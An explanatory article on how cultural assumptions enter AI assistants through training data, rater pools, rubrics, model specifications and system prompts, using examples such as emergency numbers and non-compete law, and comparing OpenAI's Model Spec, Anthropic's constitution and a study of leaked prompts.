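# Cultural assumptions in AI product design: defaults, prompts and evaluation criteria

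## How an AI product is specified: prompts, defaults and grading criteria

Cultural assumptions in AI product design are beliefs about a user's country, values and manners that a company builds into an AI system, deliberately or not. Most of the research concerns chatbots and assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each is built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. To turn the model into a product, a company trains it further, writes down how it should behave, gives it standing instructions and grades its answers. At each step, someone either decides what a user in Lagos or Lima should get or leaves it open.

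The answer to "What is the emergency phone number?" is 911 in the United States and 112 in Spain. The question is underspecified because its right answer depends on a fact the user left out, in this case the country. Often the missing fact is the user's locale, meaning a country or region with its own laws, prices, measures and customs. The language of the question does not always identify the locale. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that French is an official language of 29 countries. Its examples include a reply of "911" to the emergency question in Spanish, which is right for Mexico and wrong for Spain.

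### From base model to user

A developer starts by training a base model, which only continues text. Given the emergency question, it produces whatever is likely to follow, which may be a number or another question, since questions often come in lists. The developer's staff choose the training text, including how much of it comes from each country and language. They usually don't pick an answer about emergency numbers at this stage, so if 911 follows such questions in the training text more often than 112 does, the model is more likely to produce 911.

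Instruction tuning trains the base model further so that it follows requests as an assistant. Staff or contractors write sample requests with good replies, and training pushes the model towards similar replies. A contractor who writes "Call 911" as a good reply makes the US emergency number the default, perhaps without noticing. More often, no sample covers emergency numbers, and the model follows patterns from other samples, such as answering at once, listing numbers for several countries or asking where the user is.

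Developers usually go on to train the assistant on judgments of quality. One way is to show people two answers, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the assistant's training then favours answers with high scores. In the standard form, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Nothing in this formula stands for who the person is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the raters live in the United States and like a bare "911", while the other 20% live elsewhere and prefer a reply that asks for the country. The best-fitting gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4 points in favour of "911". A fact about the company's recruitment has become a fact about the quality of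 an answer. If nobody thinks about where the raters live, the hiring budget and the contractor's location decide.

The other common way to grade is with a rubric, a list of criteria that often have weights. Domain experts write some rubrics; physicians, for example, wrote the ones in HealthBench, OpenAI's test for health conversations. For a question about emergency numbers, a rubric's author might give five points for the correct number for the user's country, give three for stating which country the answer assumes, and subtract two for needless length. For a user in Spain, a bare "911" would score zero, and "112, if you are in Spain" would score eight. If the only criterion were "answers directly", the bare "911" would get full marks. When no criterion mentions the user's country, an answer for the wrong country may lose no points.

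Rubrics are used in training and in benchmarks, which compare systems using a fixed set of test questions and a scoring method. Few companies can pay people to read every answer, so much of the grading is done by an AI judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. When a criterion is open to interpretation, such as "clear" or "appropriate", how the judge applies it depends on the judge's own training.

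A specification is a document in which a developer states how its model should behave. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own a constitution. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. OpenAI also takes public feedback, but its employees make the decisions. It describes the document as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how far the models fall short of that target, including in their default behaviours. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a company intends, but much weaker evidence of what users get.

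A large part of such a document concerns defaults. A default is what the system does or assumes when the user has not specified what they want; OpenAI calls this the assistant's "best guess" behaviour. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by authority. Root rules, which nobody can override, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of the developer who builds on the model, those of the user, and finally guidelines, which context alone can override. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026.

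When a request's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the assistant to give a robust answer or a "safe guess", state its assumptions, and ask the user a question where appropriate. Its examples show how much this leaves to judgment. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and note that the user may have meant another Rochester; asking first counts as a violation. If a user asks for the Giants' roster, guessing without context counts as a violation. The assistant should ask which team the user means, because the name could refer to a San Francisco baseball team, a New York football team or a Japanese baseball team.

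OpenAI's general test is to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The test doesn't settle the emergency question, because a wrong number and a delay could both be serious. The obvious solution is to give a number, say which country it is for, and ask where the user is in the same reply, though the test does not require this. For ambiguous instructions in general, OpenAI wants the model to assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being", but it does not specify which population that average refers to.

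The next instructions come from the product's developer, in a system prompt that the model receives before the user writes anything. (OpenAI calls its own messages "system" messages and those of its business customers "developer" messages, but both are system prompts in the ordinary sense.) Neumann, Pi and Singh explain in *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) that these instructions last through the conversation and take precedence over what the user types. Most providers keep them confidential, and a developer can change them immediately by editing the text, without retraining the model. A Spanish insurer that runs a chatbot on someone else's model could add "Our customers are in Spain" so that the chatbot gives the right emergency number. If the insurer does not think to do this, the number the chatbot gives depends on the model's specification and training.

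The user can add "in Spain" to the question, or the product may already have the country stored in a saved preference or a memory of earlier conversations. Researchers often test a related remedy, the country instruction (also called cultural prompting), which tells the model to answer as, or for, a person from a named country. Mor-Lan and colleagues used a simpler version, placing the label "Locale: Mexico" in front of their questions. All these remedies depend on somebody knowing that the model needs to be told the country, and a user who is confidently told to call 911 has no sign that the model guessed it.

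A system's affected community consists of everyone whose life it affects, whether or not they use it or anyone consulted them about it. If a user asks a question on behalf of a neighbour who has collapsed, the neighbour is part of that community.

### Why presets matter: the default effect

Users can correct a product's wrong guess, but they may not, because people tend to keep the preset option. Psychologists call this the default effect. In the classic demonstration, an online experiment published in 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine moving to a new state and confirming or changing their organ donor status. Although changing the answer took only one click, 42% agreed to donate when the preset was "not a donor", compared with 82% when it was "donor".

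A replication of this experiment found an effect in the same direction, but a much smaller one. In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in the United States with a final sample of 1,920 participants across two groups. They found 62.5% consent under the "not a donor" preset and 73.5% under the "donor" preset, a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 40 in the original. The "donor" preset multiplied the odds of consent by about 1.7, compared with about 5.9 in the original. The same team also repeated a well-known experiment on signing up for health surveys and found no overall default effect (60.5% against 61.1%), but the wording of the option made a very large difference.

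In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020) reviewed experiments and comparisons between and within countries. They concluded that rates of consent, organ donation and transplantation are higher where the law presumes consent, and that the legal default is one factor among many.

The analogy to AI products is useful but loose. Participants in the donation experiments saw the preset and knew they could change it, whereas a chatbot user often sees only an answer, with no visible setting to change. An AI default could therefore be harder to override than one on a donor form, since people cannot reject an assumption they have not noticed. It could also be easier to override, since users can simply rephrase a question and often do. Neither donation experiment measured these effects. The experiments support only the more modest point that a setting is not harmless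 just because people are free to change it.

### What "culture" means, and how surveys measure it

In this literature, "culture" means the norms, values and everyday facts that a group of people share. This includes the emergency number, the age at which people retire, whether they take off their shoes indoors, and what a grown daughter owes her parents. Most studies use a country as a stand-in for a culture, because laws and survey data come by country. This loses a great deal, because it puts a Basque fisherman and a Madrid banker in the same culture and splits a diaspora that spans five countries into five cultures. To compare a model's answers with what people in a country think, researchers mostly use two existing instruments.

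In the World Values Survey, social scientists have interviewed nationally representative samples in almost 100 countries since 1981. They ask questions such as how important God is in the respondent's life and whether most people can be trusted. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed ten such indicators into a map with two axes. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance and political participation. The two axes account for more than 70% of the variation between countries on those ten indicators. A researcher can put the same questions to a language model and plot its answers on the same map. However, the map shows each country as a single point, an average that hides disagreements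 within the country.

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, based his cultural dimensions on questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries filled in around 1970. He first derived four: power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism against collectivism, uncertainty avoidance, and "masculinity" against "femininity" (competition and achievement against care and quality of life). Long-term orientation and indulgence came later. In the original scores for individualism, the United States stands at 91 and Guatemala at 6. The current questionnaire has four questions for each dimension. Researchers compute a country's score from weighted differences between the average answers, plus a constant that shifts the whole scale, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with others from the same study. Critics have long objected that one company's staff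 cannot represent a nation. Hofstede himself warned against applying country scores to individuals, a warning that applies to using them to guess what a particular user would like to hear.

### Facts, values and style

Discussions of cultural bias in AI often run together three types of default that call for different evidence and different remedies.

Factual defaults concern matters such as law, units, prices and dates. Examples include the emergency number, the legal drinking age and the end of the tax year. Once the country is known, researchers can usually look up the answer and mark a reply right or wrong. Mor-Lan and colleagues study only this type and treat values as a separate, equally important matter.

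Value defaults concern what matters in a decision. When a man of 28 asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near his ageing parents, the system must give some weight to family duty and some to personal choice. Knowing his country is not enough to set those weights. A survey can measure what share of his compatriots put duty first, but he may belong to the minority, and he may be asking because he doubts the majority view. Scoring a model by its distance from a national average therefore assumes that the model ought to match that average.

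Style defaults determine how direct, warm and long a system's responses are. In January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of one ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2 Instant, to make its default personality "more conversational", though users could still choose another tone in the settings. A tone that sounds friendly in one place can sound overfamiliar in another, even though changing it alters no facts and favours neither duty nor choice.

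Companies classify their defaults in other ways. OpenAI does so by how easily a user can override them. Tone and style can change with the context, while truthfulness and objectivity change only on explicit instruction. It is not obvious where an assumed country fits in this scheme, because it seems to be a matter of accuracy, yet the model is supposed to infer it from context, as with the Giants. Different types of default can also interact in a single reply. A preference for short answers is a matter of style, but a one-line answer to the emergency question has room for only one number, and none for asking where the user is.

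## The argument that no default is neutral, and its critics

A company whose chatbot gives everyone 911 as the emergency number may hold no view about users in Spain. Critics reply that the company's views don't matter, because someone in Madrid gets the wrong number and a different design would have given the right one. This argument predates chatbots, and its best-known examples concern bridges and farm machinery.

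### Designs that favour some people

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical objects can embody power and authority. In Winner's view, some technologies force a political arrangement on whoever adopts them. An atom bomb, for example, needs a rigid chain of command under any government. Other technologies are flexible, and when their designers choose one of several possible arrangements, they settle a question about who gets what. AI defaults are flexible in this sense, since a company can choose defaults that assume a different country, or none.

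Winner's most famous example is doubtful. Many overpasses on Long Island's parkways are very low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the curb. According to Winner, the planner Robert Moses had them built low to keep twelve-foot buses, and the poor and Black New Yorkers who rode them, from reaching the beach. The evidence comes from Robert Caro's biography of Moses. The sociologist Bernward Joerges disputed the story in 1999, pointing out that the authorities barred buses from the parkways anyway.

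The argument does not depend on the bridges, because a design can exclude people without anyone intending harm. Buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled Americans out of public life, which Winner attributes to long neglect rather than intention. Researchers at the University of California developed the mechanical tomato harvester from the late 1940s. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it made sense only for very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs had gone by the late 1970s, though nobody had plotted this. A chatbot that answers every legal question with American law looks much more like the harvester than the bridges.

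Winner adds that designers are freest the first time they introduce a technology, before investment and habit fix their choices. This is only partly true of AI products. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but it is much harder to replace the training text or a benchmark that a whole field already uses.

Value sensitive design turns this sort of criticism into a working procedure, which Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing at the University of Washington around 1990. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning argue that a design makes some values easier to realise and others harder, and that the rest depends on what people do with it. For example, a screwdriver can be used to dig up weeds but works poorly as a ladle. They reject both the idea that designers permanently fix a technology's values and the idea that society alone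 decides what a technology does.

The procedure combines three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat as a project develops. In a conceptual investigation, they identify whom the system affects, including people who never use it, and define the values at stake. In an empirical investigation, they study those people through interviews, surveys or observation. In a technical investigation, they examine what the mechanism makes easy or hard, or build a better one.

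An early project on web cookies, the small files by which sites recognise a browser, used all three. The team defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They checked five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria and found that in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without telling the user. So they modified the Mozilla browser to show each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived. Trials during the project showed that people who face too many requests for consent may stop paying attention and click automatically, so the team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

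Value sensitive design also has critics. Friedman and colleagues define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected that this confuses moral values with mere preferences. Despite this broad definition, Friedman and colleagues hold that people everywhere share some values but put them into practice differently. For example, Inuit families in an igloo have no separate rooms, but they have conventions that protect privacy.

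### From some designs to every choice

Winner wrote about technologies case by case. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) argues much more broadly that any decision in a language model evaluation can carry cultural assumptions, however routine it looks.

Those who argue that no default is neutral draw examples from every stage of AI development. Researchers test whether models can judge the mood of beer reviews, a skill of little use where alcohol is illegal, but rarely test whether models can polish the English of non-native speakers, which millions of people need. Western readers tend to prefer concise, linear prose, so a good essay from elsewhere may score poorly on a criterion such as "well-structured". Chinese and Japanese raters favour the middle of a satisfaction scale, while Americans readily give high scores. Asking raters to choose between two answers avoids this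 problem, but the results still depend on who the raters are. A literal translation of "Good question!" is grammatical in Korean but sounds awkward, and a Korean email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season, which few English-based tests would reward.

These are persuasive examples of what can happen. Oh and colleagues sometimes go further and claim that every choice does carry cultural consequences, which is harder to support. They cite a finding that 28% of MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, requires culturally sensitive knowledge. That is a lot for a test with a reputation for neutrality, but the other 72% doesn't require such knowledge. Somebody still decided to test those other subjects, but if that alone makes them cultural, then "cultural" means little more than "chosen by someone", and the claim can no longer be wrong.

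Oh and colleagues make a related complaint that tests openly about culture reduce it to trivia, since a model can pass by naming the right holiday dish. In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined cultural benchmarks for six such flaws. They find the best-known flaw, treating a country as a culture, in six of the 21 benchmarks in their table, including one that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label. A more common flaw, letting a few annotators stand for a whole group, appears in 16. Six benchmarks treat a majority judgment as the correct answer, so a model that gives a minority view loses marks. Because the researchers handpicked the benchmarks, these counts do not show how common the flaws are in general.

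In *Culture in the Code*, Schmer-Galunder (2026) doubts that better tests would solve the problem. AI developers assume that they can infer people's values from their behaviour and measure them, that the measurements capture what matters, and that a machine should maximise them. An anthropologist would question all of these assumptions. A wink and a twitch are the same movement of the eyelid, and only someone who knows the situation can tell them apart. Courage does not mean taking as many risks as possible. This criticism is effective, particularly against rubrics that award points for "respect", but it is less help to a company that must soon decide what its product says. The anthropologist's own method is to live with the people concerned for one to three years, which Schmer-Galunder admits is impractical here.

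Lockwood (2026) takes the strongest position, arguing in *Equity Bias* that neutral systems are impossible because all knowledge comes from some standpoint, and that developers should make their bias visible and open to challenge. The advice is sensible, but the argument is too broad, because it applies equally to "The emergency number in Spain is 112", which also comes from some standpoint and is still correct.

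A narrower argument survives these criticisms. The system has to respond somehow to an underspecified question, even if only by asking for more information. Whatever it does will suit some people better than others, and the company could have made it do something else. The company is therefore distributing benefits and burdens among its users, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. It does not follow that every choice is equally partial, or that no choice could be justified to everyone it affects.

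### The case for a floor

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, approve of AI adapting where a fact is missing. They also want it to adapt its language, formality, date formats and the holidays it mentions. On real trade-offs, such as individual against family or growth against conservation, they want it to adjust its advice or lay out the range of reasonable views. They object to any adaptation beyond this.

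However much the system adapts, they hold it to a minimum standard that is the same everywhere. It should solve the user's actual problem as well as it can while staying accurate, honest and lawful. It may not break these limits to give a more useful answer, and it should refuse if no answer meets them. For instance, it can write a persuasive sales pitch but not a fake testimonial, and it should not help a user arrange a bribe, even where officials expect one.

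They reason that a system that reflected what people believe would have to endorse many views that AI companies publicly reject. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Sex between consenting adults of the same sex is a crime in 67 countries, and across much of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa majorities reject homosexuality. In their view, a model that reproduces each population's prejudices is still biased, and only the bias varies from one population to another. A company must either reflect such views where they dominate or override them.

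Kazeev and Phan also think that neutrality is impossible here, but they draw the opposite practical conclusion. Since the company will be overriding somebody, they argue, it should do so openly and by a stated standard. Oh and colleagues, on the other side, say outright that they do not want uncritical acceptance of every cultural norm. The two sides disagree mainly about how much belongs in the floor and who gets to decide.

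Some of the evidence for the floor is weaker than it looks. Roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt told the World Values Survey that people commonly get jobs through *wasta* (personal connections). In the European Union, 68% agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services. These answers describe how things work, and someone who hates the system would give the same ones. Better evidence is that fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable.

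More seriously, the floor may not exclude what Kazeev and Phan want it to exclude. None of its four parts mentions equality or rights. Accuracy rules out calling homosexuality a disease, but their test leaves a value open to local adaptation if no external benchmark shows one side to be correct and neither side breaches the floor. They say gender roles have no such benchmark, so a model could apparently recommend whatever gender roles the user's country prefers. Lawfulness does not help much, because they mean by it rules that bind everyone predictably, and such rules can be unjust. To exclude such cases, they would need to add a moral commitment such as equal treatment, which nobody can check against reality the way they can check a date.

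Kazeev and Phan also consider the objection that the floor is itself a product of Western Enlightenment thinking. They concede that any defence of it comes from some tradition, but answer that its parts, unlike popular opinion, reflect something outside anyone's preferences. This answer works well for accuracy, because whether a vaccine protects children does not depend on whom one asks. It works less well for competence, because someone has to decide which results count. An adviser could judge a choice of school by the child's later earnings, the child's independence or the effect on the community. Kazeev and Phan would judge it by the user's goal.

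Even supposedly easy cases can be difficult. They recommend adapting to local conventions but exempt units of measurement, arguing that imperial units offend "science and common sense". A cook in Ohio who owns measuring cups but no scales may disagree, since a recipe in grams would be hard to follow.

### Stereotyping the user

Suppose a company does adapt its assistant to the user's country. The 28-year-old choosing between a job abroad and his ageing parents is Korean, so the assistant stresses duty to family. It has based its answer on a statistic about Koreans rather than on him. Friedman and colleagues saw the same danger in personas, the users that designers invent to represent a group. A persona's traits need to fit together socially, which tends to produce a stereotype.

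The practice also hides disagreement. ChatGPT tends to discuss gun control in terms of individual liberty, which looks American, but Oh and colleagues point out that many Americans put public safety first. A model tuned to sound more American would misrepresent them. The harm is probably worst for people whose views are unwelcome at home. A woman who rejects her relatives' ideas about marriage may ask a chatbot because she cannot ask her neighbours, but an assistant tuned to her country's prevailing views would tell her what her neighbours would.

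Some evidence now supports this objection. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They screened for lasting ties to the culture as well as nationality, and sampled across age, gender, and region or ethnic group. Participants filled in value questionnaires and also said which values they would put first in concrete situations. Telling a language model to answer as a member of one of these cultures brought it closer to the human answers, so country is informative. But the simulated answers varied less than the real ones and leaned towards particular subgroups. The questionnaires were also a weak guide to people's priorities, which could reverse from one topic to the next. If a value profile is such a poor predictor of what people will put first in a given situation, nationality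 is unlikely to be a better one.

But a system that refuses to adapt still doesn't treat the user as an individual. It gives him somebody else's average, most likely that of whichever population dominates the training text. Kazeev and Phan call career advice that presumes individualism in a collectivist user incompetent, and that seems right. AlKhamissi and colleagues keep the nation as one layer among several, which is useful for things like regulation. It seems reasonable, then, to treat the fact that the man is Korean as good evidence about which tax rules apply to him, but at most as a reason to raise the subject of his parents, and he can say how much that matters.

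### "Is this contract enforceable?"

This is Kazeev and Phan's own example of a question with a missing fact. They regard American law as an accidental default here, a by-product of how developers train and test models. Researchers have since measured how often models answer as if the user were in the United States. Californian courts will almost always refuse to enforce a contract that forbids an employee to join a competitor for a year. German courts may well enforce it, provided the employer agreed to pay at least half of the employee's former salary for that year. Florida law is far friendlier to employers than California's, so even knowing that the user is in the United States isn't enough to answer the question.

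Sometimes the missing fact can be found or inferred. The contract may name the law that governs it, although courts in many places apply local employment protections regardless. Kazeev and Phan also suggest using the conversation history, the user's internet address or the language of the question, and they consider it best to ask a clarifying question. If these clues are not enough, the company has four options.

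| Policy | A typical reply | Main cost | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Where do you work?" | An extra message, and giving away a location | Everyone, including people for whom a guess would have been right |
| Answer generally | "It depends on how long and how broad the ban is." | Nothing to act on | Mostly people who cannot afford a lawyer |
| Compare countries | "Usually void in California; often valid in Germany if the employer pays." | Length and omissions | People whose country is not on the list |
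| Assume one country | "No, it is void." | A wrong answer that looks right | People outside the assumed place |

Assuming that users live in one place does no harm to those who do. Let *p* be their share of the users, *h* the harm of a wrong answer and *c* the inconvenience of answering a question. The average harm per user is then (1 − *p*)*h* if the product assumes and *c* if it asks. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong answer is 50 times as bad as a question, with *h* = 50 and *c* = 1. If 90% of users live in the assumed place, the average harm is 5 from assuming and 1 from asking, so the company should ask. If 99% do, the average harm from assuming falls to 0.5, so the company should assume, although each person in the remaining 1% still suffers the full 50. OpenAI's test for when to ask does not specify whether to average harm across users in this way. A company that averages will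 find it easiest to justify defaults that suit its largest market.

Stating the assumption helps, because a reader in Munich who sees "In California, no" knows to write back. This reduces the harm from a bad decision to an extra message, but only outsiders still have to send one. Oh and colleagues use the term "cultural prompt engineering tax" for this kind of burden, in which some users must keep adding information or instructions that others can leave out.

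Even a general answer about the law draws on a particular legal system. A reply that every contract needs offer, acceptance and consideration (something of value from each side) describes English and American law, but French, German and Scottish law do not require consideration. Saying that it depends on where the user works would be correct everywhere but would not help the user.

Comparison works better for questions about values than for questions about law. The man with the ageing parents can choose among several reasonable views. An employee in Munich cannot choose Californian law, so most of a legal comparison is irrelevant to them, and the comparison may leave out the Ghanaian law that a worker in Accra needs.

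Asking is neutral in that it favours no country's law, but it burdens some users more than others. The question is easy for someone with a local employer, and hard for a Pole who works from home for a company in Delaware and does not know whose law applies. An extra message takes longer in a second language or on a poor connection. An undocumented worker may not want to say where the job is. The wording can also be biased, since "Which state are you in?" assumes the user is in the United States. If an assistant asks about everything, the numbness that worried the cookie researchers may set in, though their evidence comes from browsers and does not show which users would tire first.

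Asking users which country they are in removes the burden that an unstated American default places on people abroad, but it puts a smaller burden on everyone, including Americans who used to get the right answer immediately. This is fairer, though it still burdens some users more than others. Storing the answer would save users from repeating it, but the company would then have a record of where they live, and that record could lead to wrong answers when they move or ask on behalf of a cousin overseas. The few seconds it takes to ask are worthwhile for almost everyone who needs an employment contract, but not for someone who needs an ambulance.

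## What published and leaked instructions say

OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents about how their models should behave. Many companies' system prompts are also public, some released officially and many leaked. These texts show the defaults a company chose, along with some habits its writers may not have noticed, such as giving a temperature without a unit.

### OpenAI's rules on place and neutrality

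OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars localisation of ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products from overriding any principle that ranks above a guideline, except to comply with the law. OpenAI kept this rule when it revised the document in December 2025. Directness, warmth and a professional tone are guidelines, so a Japanese version of ChatGPT could be more formal and less direct. It could not be less honest or less objective, because those principles rank higher.

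An instruction to be "rationally optimistic" also ranks above the guidelines. OpenAI bases it on the view that technology has consistently created more opportunities and abundance. Read literally, the rules let OpenAI make its assistant less direct for a particular country, but not less optimistic about progress. This distinction is odd, since confidence in technology is at least as culturally specific as a preference for directness.

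If local law forces a change to an answer, OpenAI wants the assistant to tell the user what kind of information it removed and why, and to identify anything it added.

On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should describe laws, social norms and "varying cultural perspectives" without taking a side. It should say plainly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When several views deserve discussion, it should give each attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance is the difficult criterion, because the share of people who accept corporal punishment or arranged marriage depends heavily on which country one counts.

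A similar problem affects OpenAI's advice on "less mainstream" traditions, which the assistant should present respectfully and in context. One example is about the jirga, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. OpenAI's preferred answer explains why people value jirgas and adds that critics fault some rulings for departing from national law or human rights standards. OpenAI treats saying that modern courts should replace jirgas as a violation. The preferred answer is good, but it is written from a particular cultural viewpoint, since readers wouldn't expect an answer about American juries to mention that they depart from Pashtun custom.

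Some of the examples take the United States for granted. A weather forecast gives "a high of 75 degrees", which makes sense only in Fahrenheit. When a user asks whether it is all right to celebrate Independence Day, the preferred answer never establishes which country's, though it would suit most countries that have one. Other examples refer to a garden measured in metres, the population of Paraguay and the mayor of Toronto. These details are minor, but they matter because OpenAI intends its examples to demonstrate the desired style of response as well as the principle.

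The instructions on personal decisions matter more. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume, without evidence to the contrary, that users have a weak preference for "self-actualization", kindness, truth and human flourishing. In one example a user wonders whether a relationship is over, and OpenAI praises the preferred answer for supporting the user's autonomy in big life decisions. An assistant trained this way would probably help the 28-year-old with ageing parents work out what he wants. Many people would consider that exactly right, but others would say that his parents also have a claim on him, whatever he prefers.

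OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence alone cannot settle what "helpful and safe" means. It describes the meaning as the product of "inherently value-laden decision-making" and gives this as a reason for publishing the rules.

### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on explanation and judgment than on rules with worked examples. On contested political and moral questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so even if some people dislike the answer. Businesses that build on Claude can adjust these defaults within limits.

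Anthropic also wants people of many traditions, religions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude, and it warns Claude against flattening the world's diversity. Where traditions disagree, however, it wants Claude to give special weight to the strands that stress cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together.

This is a substantive moral position, familiar from liberal political philosophy. Someone who believes that divine law outranks compromise has no reason to accept it as neutral. Anthropic could fairly reply that a system serving believers of every kind needs some rule for handling their disagreements, and that a rule of compromise requires less of each believer than a rule written by any one of them. That defence is inadequate only if one expects neutrality, which Anthropic does not quite claim.

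In one of Anthropic's examples, a business tells Claude to answer only in formal English, and a customer then writes in French. The business may have wanted English in every case, or it may have cared only about formality and not considered French speakers. If the context doesn't settle this, Claude might answer formally in both languages. This treats the ambiguity as the business's oversight, which the customer doesn't have to correct.

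### One system prompt, line by line

A system prompt shapes the product more directly than a constitution does. Anthropic publishes the main part of the prompts for its Claude apps, including the one it released for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The table uses that prompt as an example and paraphrases the lines that seem to assume a particular culture.

| Instruction to Claude | What it takes for granted | Type of default |
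|---|---|---|
| Never open by praising the question; skip the flattery | Getting to the point is polite | Style |
| Be warm and empathetic in casual or emotional conversations | People welcome warmth from a stranger | Style |
| Answer simple questions concisely, and avoid lists in small talk | A short answer does not seem curt | Style |
| When refusing, do not explain what the request could lead to, since that sounds preachy | A bare refusal offends less than a lecture | Style and values |
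| If a request is ambiguous, assume that the user wants something legal | It is clear whose law applies | Fact |
| Treat as a minor anyone under 18, and anyone older who is a minor in their region | 18 is the lowest acceptable threshold anywhere | Fact and values |
| Donald Trump won the US presidential election of November 2024 | Users will ask about American politics | Fact |

Of these, only the line about minors mentions the user's region. Local law can raise the age but not lower it. OpenAI uses the same cutoff. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces special principles for users aged 13 to 17.

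The election line has a practical purpose. The vote took place shortly before the model's training data ended, so the model might not have reliably identified the winner. But Canada and Germany both changed leaders in the spring of 2025, after the data ended, and the instructions have no such line for either country.

The ban on flattery is harder to classify. It looks like a preference for American directness, but saying "Great question!" is also a rather American habit. Oh and colleagues pointed out that such praise sounds awkward when translated literally into Korean, so the ban may make Claude's Korean replies less American. Marking lines this way takes judgment, and a reader from Korea or Nigeria would no doubt produce a different table.

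### What hundreds of prompts contain

One prompt is weak evidence about the industry. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts, about 370 of them distinct, from 62 companies' chat assistants, coding tools and other products. Only 31 are official, all from Anthropic. The rest are leaks or reconstructions of uncertain accuracy.

A simple program divided the prompts into paragraph-sized blocks and assigned each block to one of eight categories by its vocabulary. About 58% of the words fell under tools and procedures, 12% under formatting and style, and 5% under safety policy. Among the emphatic lines, which used words such as "NEVER" and "IMPORTANT", 639 concerned tool use and 56 harmful content.

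These percentages are rough. In a check of 48 blocks, the program labelled 35 correctly, including only four out of six in each of the tools and safety categories. Errors on that scale are unlikely to close a gap between 58% and 5%. Patsakis and colleagues conclude that people should read leaked prompts as configuration files rather than as confessions of a company's values. This is a useful corrective, though, as they acknowledge, word counts are a poor measure of importance. The five-word sentence "Our customers are in Spain" could change thousands of answers.

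They also found, incidentally, that no prompt was substantially in a language other than English, even though the companies include China's Tencent. The largest study of system prompts is therefore a study of English prompts. The collectors may have missed prompts in other languages, so the finding does not show that companies everywhere write theirs in English.

Companies also reuse each other's text. Half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's coding assistant also occur in the prompt for Cline, an unrelated company's coding assistant, and both prompts introduce the assistant with the same sentence, except for the name. Instructions for editing files probably carry few cultural assumptions, but a company that copied a chatbot's prompt would also copy its conventions about tone and politeness. OpenAI has placed the whole Model Spec in the public domain, so anyone can adapt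 it.

Many prompts contain mixed instructions about underspecified questions. In 85 files, the researchers found both instructions to ask clarifying questions and instructions not to. These may apply to different situations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. But they could support either choice when a model must decide whether to ask for the user's country.

Official prompts can also mislead by omission. For five Claude models, Patsakis and colleagues compared Anthropic's published prompt with a leaked version:

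| | Published prompts | Leaked prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 3,080 words | 20,215 words |
| Share on safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share on tools and procedures | 17.1% | 57.2% |

In four of the five pairs, the leaked text contained at least three-quarters of the published text. Anthropic apparently publishes the part about conduct and leaves out most of the part about tools. The leaked versions contain more about safety (roughly 1,800 words against 1,060, calculated by multiplying the averages) and far more about everything else. Anyone who looks for cultural assumptions only in the published prompts will miss those in the omitted tool instructions, which could include where a search tool should look for a shop.

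### Whether the instructions serve users

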